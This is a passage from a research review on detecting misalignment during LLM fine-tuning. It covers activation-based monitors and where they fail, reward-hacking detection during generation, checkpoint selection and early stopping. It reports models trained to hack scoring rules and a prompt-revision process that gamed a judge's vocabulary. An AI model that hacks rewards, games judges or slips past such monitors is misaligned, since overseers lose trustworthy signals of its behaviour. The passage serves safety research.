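For each of seven traits, they wrote five standing instructions calling for the trait and five calling for its opposite, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each prompt, before it began to answer. The trait's direction is the average of the 150 activations from prompts calling for the trait minus the average of the 150 from prompts calling for its opposite, scaled to length 1. At every checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far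 its average activation had moved along each direction, which takes much less computation than testing answers.

They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. Runs on four datasets served to fit a monitor for each model. The monitor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it predicted the share of misaligned answers from the seven movements. The researchers then tested the monitors on runs with three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its usable answers to be misaligned, which was true of 217 of the 468 test checkpoints. For comparison, they fitted monitors to other signals from the same runs:

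| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along a persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the movement in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The seven traits did better partly because their monitor used a random forest, while the persona monitor used a linear formula. With a linear formula, the seven traits missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of the safe ones, and the AUROC was about 0.94 for both monitors. A single persona vector is therefore about as informative as the seven traits unless the monitor can combine the traits nonlinearly.

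The monitor gave little advance warning. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it first raised the alarm before the answers crossed the 6% threshold. In 16 it did so at the same checkpoint, and in the other four it did so afterwards. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor mainly as an inexpensive way to decide when to run a full test of the answers.

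The low rate of false alarms is also less impressive than it looks, because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from a test dataset that hardly changed the models' activations. This dataset, one of three, consists of number sequences intended to cause misalignment, but it didn't cause any in these models. All five false alarms came from the other 95 safe checkpoints, a rate of about 5%. However, they all occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so a developer might have welcomed them.

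In a harder test, the researchers trained each model on 1,000 reckless answers to questions about extreme sports, and separately on sensible answers to the same questions. The sensible answers also moved the activations, in Llama's case 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but they caused almost no misalignment. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged only 0.9% of the safe ones, so it was responding to more than how far the activations moved.

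Movement along the direction for a trait, such as power-seeking, can help predict misalignment without showing that the trait itself has changed. The choice of traits matters, since seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints in the main test. But the traits that contributed most in one model were often unimportant in another, and honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone gave the same decisions as all seven of the original traits.

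### Where a fitted monitor stops working

A developer can reuse the monitor only on training similar to the runs used to fit it. Nghiem and colleagues tested several departures:

| Situation | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Same models and training method, new datasets | 1.8% |
| Training all parameters instead of an adapter | about 22% |
| Fitting without harmful advice or extreme sports | 68% |
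| Qwen 14B, with a monitor fitted to smaller models | 100% |
| Qwen 14B, after refitting on its own runs | 16.4% |

Training all the parameters produced nearly all of the change in activations within 10 steps, whereas training an adapter took roughly 60. The monitor still ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUROC above 0.9, but its threshold was wrong. To correct the threshold, a developer needs examples of dangerous and safe checkpoints from the new kind of run. Testing the monitor on the same runs used for the correction will make it look better than it is.

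The result for the fitting data shows a more serious limit. To fit a good monitor, the developer needs training runs that have already gone wrong, preferably in several ways. The method is therefore better suited to a known problem in a process the developer repeats often than to a failure nobody has seen before.

The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and refitting it didn't make it comparably reliable. One likely reason is that it measures movement away from the starting model, and a model that starts out misaligned may not move much further. This would be a problem for developers who begin each round of training from the previous round's model. The trait directions also come from the starting model, so they may become less accurate as training changes how the network represents those traits.

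Model size also limits the evidence. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests on insecure code, only the largest open models were consistently affected, but most tests of internal monitors use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Those tests have some value because harmful advice does misalign small models, but they don't show what happens in the models most at risk from other data. Fierro and Roger proposed a monitor that compares the change in a model's parameters with a known misalignment direction. Schreiber and Goldstein consider it promising but note that the evidence for it comes only from models with 7 billion parameters.

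Most of these studies also fine-tune models on deliberately harmful answers. In ordinary preference training, the chosen answers are usually acceptable and the unwanted changes are subtler. Nghiem and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results extend to reinforcement learning or to other kinds of misalignment.

### Reward hacking within an answer

Researchers can also monitor activations while a model is writing. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two adapters for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit a scoring rule instead of doing the task properly.

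They next trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. A classifier for each of the model's last four layers used these features to estimate, at every token, the probability that the text came from the reward-hacking adapter. The monitor averages these estimates over all tokens and layers:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} p_{t,\ell}$$

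Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens. If the averages for the four layers are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.55, which is above 0.5, so the monitor flags the answer.

The researchers tested the monitor on new adapters whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking. The average probability generally rose with that share, though it leveled off for Qwen. They also compared the monitor's decisions on individual answers with GPT-4o's. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 for these adapters.

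An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how common reward hacking was. If GPT-4o labeled 90% of an adapter's answers as hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.95. The classifiers also learned to tell two adapters apart rather than to tell honest answers from dishonest ones, so they may have picked up differences in style between the two training datasets.

Wilhelm and colleagues report that the signal often appears early in an answer, though the timing depends on the model. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's signal was strongest near the beginning of the reasoning, while Qwen's rose towards the end. A monitor could therefore interrupt some Llama answers before the user saw them, but it would have less time with Qwen. The experiment doesn't compare checkpoints within a training run, so it can't show whether the activations change before reward hacking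 becomes visible in the answers.

### Activations before fine-tuning

The earliest signals are available before fine-tuning starts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded activations in Qwen models while the models read each test question, before narrow fine-tuning and without generating answers. They measured how strongly the activations pointed along each of 150 directions, then used a regression to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to that question would be. In cross-validation, which tests the regression on questions left out of the fit, it explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions.

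Some questions are therefore more vulnerable than others, and part of the difference is present in the original model. But the regression has to learn from the answers of a model that is already misaligned, so it can't predict whether a new training run will go wrong. It could still help a developer choose revealing questions for a test.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, for a given model and harmful dataset, misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. The loss performed poorly in Nghiem and colleagues' comparison, but the two results are compatible, because a falling loss shows that a model is learning its training data, whether or not those data are harmful. A developer who already knows that a dataset is harmful can use the loss to judge how much of it the model has learned, but the loss doesn't show whether an unfamiliar dataset is making the model misaligned.

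## Choosing checkpoints and stopping runs

A developer who sees a worrying measurement during training can keep an earlier checkpoint, stop the run, refresh the data or change a setting. Keeping an earlier checkpoint uses the fewest resources, because it needs only storage and tests, and the run can continue. Stopping saves computing power but gives up any later improvement. Refreshing the data means collecting labels for new answers written by the current model. Changing a setting, such as raising $\beta$ to hold the model closer to its reference model, usually means repeating part of the run. The developer first needs to know which checkpoint is best, or whether the latest one is worse than those before it.

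### Selecting by win rate

Zhang and Ranganath, who proved that only a form of win rate is grounded in preference data, recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate and not by loss. In practice, this takes four steps:

1. Before training, set aside prompts that training won't use, and choose an opponent and a judge.
2. Save checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. Have every checkpoint answer the prompts, and have the judge compare its answers with the opponent's.
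4. Keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate, then measure its win rate again on new prompts.

Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss can go with a lower win rate even if the developer computes the loss on fresh answers. In one of their examples, there are three possible answers to a single prompt. Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model they prefer A to C 93% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the probabilities in the example give these results:

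| | Starting model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Answer B | 50% | 60% | 0.1% |
| Answer C | 40% | 30% | 19.9% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Win rate against the starting model | 50% | 51% | 78% |

A developer choosing by loss would keep model 1, which hardly differs from the starting model. Model 2 writes the best answer 80% of the time, but it has made B far less likely relative to C. This raises the average loss on pairs of B and C from 0.69 to about 3.3, although the model almost never writes B. (The paper prints losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 54% and 67%, which don't follow from its stated probabilities, but they put the models in the same order.)

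Zhang and Ranganath support the recommendation with an argument, not an experiment. In their own DPO runs, they tested the model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They measured win rates only on the selected models, using 100 prompts. Better evidence comes from the studies by Rafailov and colleagues and by Chen, Malladi and colleagues, in which the win rate fell during DPO runs with little or no sign of the drop in the logs.

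Loss may be more useful in reinforcement learning. Across Zhang and Ranganath's runs, which varied the objective, $\beta$ and the source of the preferences, a lower training loss generally went with a higher win rate. They compared separate runs, so this doesn't establish that loss can be used to pick the best checkpoint within a single run.

### Selecting by reward margin

Selecting by reward margin takes less compute, because the developer only has to calculate probabilities for stored pairs. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) kept the checkpoint with a positive margin on the largest share of held-out pairs, and broke ties by average margin. If two checkpoints both had positive margins on 70% of pairs, with average margins of 0.4 and 0.9, they would keep the one with 0.9.

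Their study aimed to estimate how much each preference dataset contributes to a trained model, so it makes sense to choose the checkpoint that has best learned the pairs. This makes less sense for choosing a model to release, because the share of positive margins is the reward accuracy in the training log, and that accuracy did not predict win rate among Rafailov and colleagues' models of the same size.

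*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes keeping the DPO checkpoint with the largest margin, on the view that this point comes before the model's answers lose their variety. If the margin grows until the end of a run, this rule selects the last checkpoint, regardless of how good its answers are.

For PPO, the same study chose a checkpoint that had a high average reward and came before a sharp fall in the standard deviation of the rewards. Such a fall can mean that the answers have become too similar, or that the model has stopped writing bad ones. For example, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half of a model's answers earn 0 and half earn 1, but it drops to 0 if every answer earns 1, even if all the answers are different.

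The chosen reward may be a better guide than the margin in some settings. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations, with different values of $\beta$, learning rates and numbers of steps, on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that require tools. A positive chosen reward was more informative than the margin or accuracy. The chosen answers were correct, so a negative chosen reward meant that training had made correct behavior less likely. In ordinary preference data, many other answers may be as good as the chosen one. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, win rates at first rose while the chosen reward fell, so rejecting every checkpoint with a negative chosen reward would have discarded some of their best models.

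### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result, as it does when a company picks the best of its private variants on Arena. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each has a true win rate of 50%. A developer tests each one on its own random sample of 500 prompts, with no ties. Each measured win rate then has a standard error of 2.24 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the expected win rate of the apparent best is

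$$50\% + 1.54 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 53.4\%$$

The gain of 3.4 points is entirely due to luck. If the developer tests the selected checkpoint on 500 new prompts, its expected win rate is 50%. With only 100 prompts per checkpoint, the top checkpoint's measured win rate would average 57.7%.

Developers usually give every checkpoint the same prompts, which reduces the inflation because an easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't change which one is highest. If the results of any two checkpoints have correlation $\rho$ across prompts, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The apparent best checkpoint then averages 52.4% with a correlation of 0.5, and 51.1% with 0.9. A fresh test is still needed, because some inflation remains and the whole set may be unusually easy or hard.

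Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate still helps if the checkpoints really differ. Suppose their true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each is again tested on its own 500 prompts. The measured win rates then have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the highest averages 54.6%. That checkpoint's true win rate averages 52.1%, so a little less than half of its apparent gain over 50% is real.

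Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much a checkpoint's apparent improvement is inflated when it is chosen and scored on the same questions. In 75 SFT runs, mostly on mathematics, they split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points more accurate than the last one on the half used for choosing, but only 0.05 points more accurate on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34).

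They also chose checkpoints with separate validation data and tested them on other questions:

| Validation data | Accuracy of answers, compared with selecting by loss | Accuracy of answers, compared with the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, about 300 examples | +0.71 | +0.01 |
| Common sense, 1,024 questions | +1.05 | +0.09 |

The figures are differences in percentage points. Both improvements over choosing by loss were statistically clear, but neither improvement over the last checkpoint was. On mathematics, choosing by loss was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. A developer who compared only the two selection methods could conclude that testing answers had found a better model, when it had only avoided the worse checkpoint chosen by loss.

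Choosing checkpoints by their answers on the full validation set, rather than on 32 examples, raised the chosen checkpoints' accuracy by 0.32 points on mathematics and 0.87 on common sense. Chang and colleagues also tried keeping the checkpoint that most often agrees with the most common answer among all the checkpoints. This method needs no answer key and performed about as well as checking accuracy.

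These runs used supervised fine-tuning, so selection may still help in preference training. The win rates of Rafailov and colleagues' largest models often peaked after a quarter of the data, and the last checkpoint is a poor default in such a run. The supervised results do provide a useful test for any selection method, which is whether the checkpoint it picks beats the last one on new prompts.

### Stopping when scores fall

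A developer can also test during a run and stop it when quality declines, rather than choosing a checkpoint afterwards. Miao and colleagues stopped runs when the outlier probability rose. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes using scores on a separate test to decide when to stop runs on computing clusters that many customers share. After each scheduled test, EvalStop compares the score with the previous one. If the score falls twice in a row, it ends the run, frees the processors and keeps the best checkpoint so far. For example, if the scores are 60, 64, 63 and 61, the run ends at the fourth test, and the customer gets the checkpoint that scored 64.

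All the reported results come from simulated training curves. The researchers didn't train any language models. They simulated 200 jobs at a time, 80% of which were reinforcement-learning runs. In 60% of these runs, the test score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other 40%, which they call healthy, the score kept rising apart from random noise. They compared EvalStop with two simpler rules:

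| Rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| EvalStop | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every run at 65% of its length | 100% | 64.5% |

EvalStop's 1.5% false-positive rate therefore applies to curves with these shapes. The rate rose with the noise in the test scores, to 7.2% at a standard deviation of 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 14% at 0.12. At that higher noise level, EvalStop also missed 30% of the declining runs.

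The chance that noise produces two declines in a row also depends on the shape of a healthy run's curve. This rarely happens while the run is still improving quickly. But if the run has leveled off and its ten test scores differ only by independent noise, there is a 77% chance of two successive declines somewhere among them. Stopping such a run loses little if it would never have improved again, but more if it had only paused. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is testing on records of real training runs.

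EvalStop saved more computing time when the simulated runs were tested more often. It saved less than 1% of the planned computing time with tests at every 30% of a run's length, 10% with tests at every 15%, and 24% with tests at every 5%. It needs two more tests after the peak, so with tests at every 30%, most of the run is over before EvalStop can end it. But more frequent tests also cost more, especially when people or an expensive judge must grade the answers.

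### The argument that training curves are blind

A rule like EvalStop's can work only if the developer runs a trusted test during training. Bajaj (2026) argues in *Evaluation Blindness* that the usual training curves can't replace this test, and calls a set of measurements blind to a failure if all of them look the same as they would in a healthy run. If the developer tracks only reward and KL divergence, those measurements are blind to reward hacking. The reward rises because training is designed to raise it, and KL divergence can stay within its limit while the answers get worse.

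The argument is sound for those two curves taken alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did predict the gold score from KL divergence, but only after using gold scores to estimate the coefficients in their formula. Other logged quantities can give some warning. In the reinforcement-learning run that the CantoneseLLM team abandoned, for example, entropy fell sharply despite the high reward. A fall in entropy is a good reason to read some answers, though it doesn't prove that they are worse.

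Bajaj also claims that production teams frequently omit the trusted evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint. This may be true, but the paper gives neither data nor a citation for it. Its dataset contains 50 incidents, 36 from public records and 14 composites that Bajaj constructed. The incidents involve deployed systems. In one, for example, a lawyer used citations that ChatGPT had invented. The finding that no alert fired in 53% of the public incidents therefore doesn't show how often developers test models during training.

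Some of the paper's other evidence also has problems. Its reference for the decline in quality under reward hacking is dated 2025 but has a preprint number from June 2026. Other work, including Gao, Schulman and Hilton's, supports the decline itself well. Bajaj's most concrete example is an error in Hugging Face's code for GRPO, which Bajaj says corrupted the updates while loss and reward looked normal. Bajaj writes that the faulty code used an average over the whole answer where it needed a separate ratio for each token. But the title of the correction, as Bajaj cites it, describes the opposite change, replacing the per-token ratio with the average. The paper also shows no curves from an affected run.

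### Selection as a form of optimization

Even a trusted test becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to make choices. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* treats selection as a form of optimization, like training, because both favor whatever scores high, including whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

Suppose the checkpoint at step 400 has a true win rate of 52% and the one at step 800 has a true win rate of 50%. The later checkpoint writes longer answers, for which the judge adds 3 points, so it scores 53% and the developer keeps it. Testing on new prompts removes the effect of luck but not this bias, because the same judge will give the long answers the same advantage. Only a different judge, or people, can reveal the bias. A gold judge may cost 20 times as much per answer, but it needs to grade only the few checkpoints still under consideration.

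A single choice among a few options applies only mild pressure. When a developer samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the KL divergence from the original model is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers shifts a model's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Choosing one of ten checkpoints is similarly mild, but developers rarely make just one choice. They may use the same score to set $\beta$, choose the data, pick a checkpoint and decide which model begins the next round. Each choice favors models that benefit from the judge's errors, and the effects can accumulate even if the score is never part of the training objective.

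An example in the same paper involves no training. An automated process revised a model's prompt and kept changes that a judge model scored highly. One change raised the share of explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision at identifying defects, which was its task, didn't change.

Internal signals have the same weakness. If a developer repeatedly keeps the runs with the lowest outlier probability, more of the remaining models may have faults that don't show up as outliers. The best protection is to reserve at least one measure for the final check. If the developer changes the training because of that measure, it becomes part of the selection process, and the final check needs a new one.

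### What developers disclose

In *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models for "sovereign AI", the developers tested the final checkpoint after two stages of DPO to see whether it was a good starting point for reinforcement learning. They used prompts they had not used for choosing the data mixture or for DPO, and measured reward@k, the reward a model can reach when it has $k$ attempts at a prompt.

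Scoring checkpoints by the best of several attempts, instead of by average reward, can change which one looks best. A model that always earns 0.6 has a higher average reward than one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. With four attempts, the second model's best reward averages 0.94, while the first model's stays at 0.6. Reinforcement learning has more room to improve the second model, because it can make the good answers more frequent. The final DPO checkpoint in *Thomson* beat the model from before DPO at every number of attempts tested. That comparison supports using DPO, but it doesn't show that the final checkpoint was better than the intermediate ones.

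The largest developers have disclosed some tests of this kind, but readers must infer much of what they did. OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update describes how the company tested the model before release. Testing checkpoints for sycophancy might have shown when the problem began, but this is an inference, and it is unclear from the account whether OpenAI had suitable checkpoints to test.

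Google DeepMind compared production Gemini models with SFT-only versions that its researchers trained for the study, so the comparison isn't evidence that the company routinely tests snapshots from its production runs. The team plans to intervene at the SFT stage, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that it will also take measurements there.

Neither account shows how often the company reviews individual training episodes, meaning the prompts, answers and rewards a model learned from. Outsiders can check more when a developer releases the materials. The Allen Institute for AI published OLMo 3's intermediate models, which let other researchers find the stages where sycophancy rose and variety fell. The CantoneseLLM team published its training curves and described the reinforcement-learning run it abandoned.
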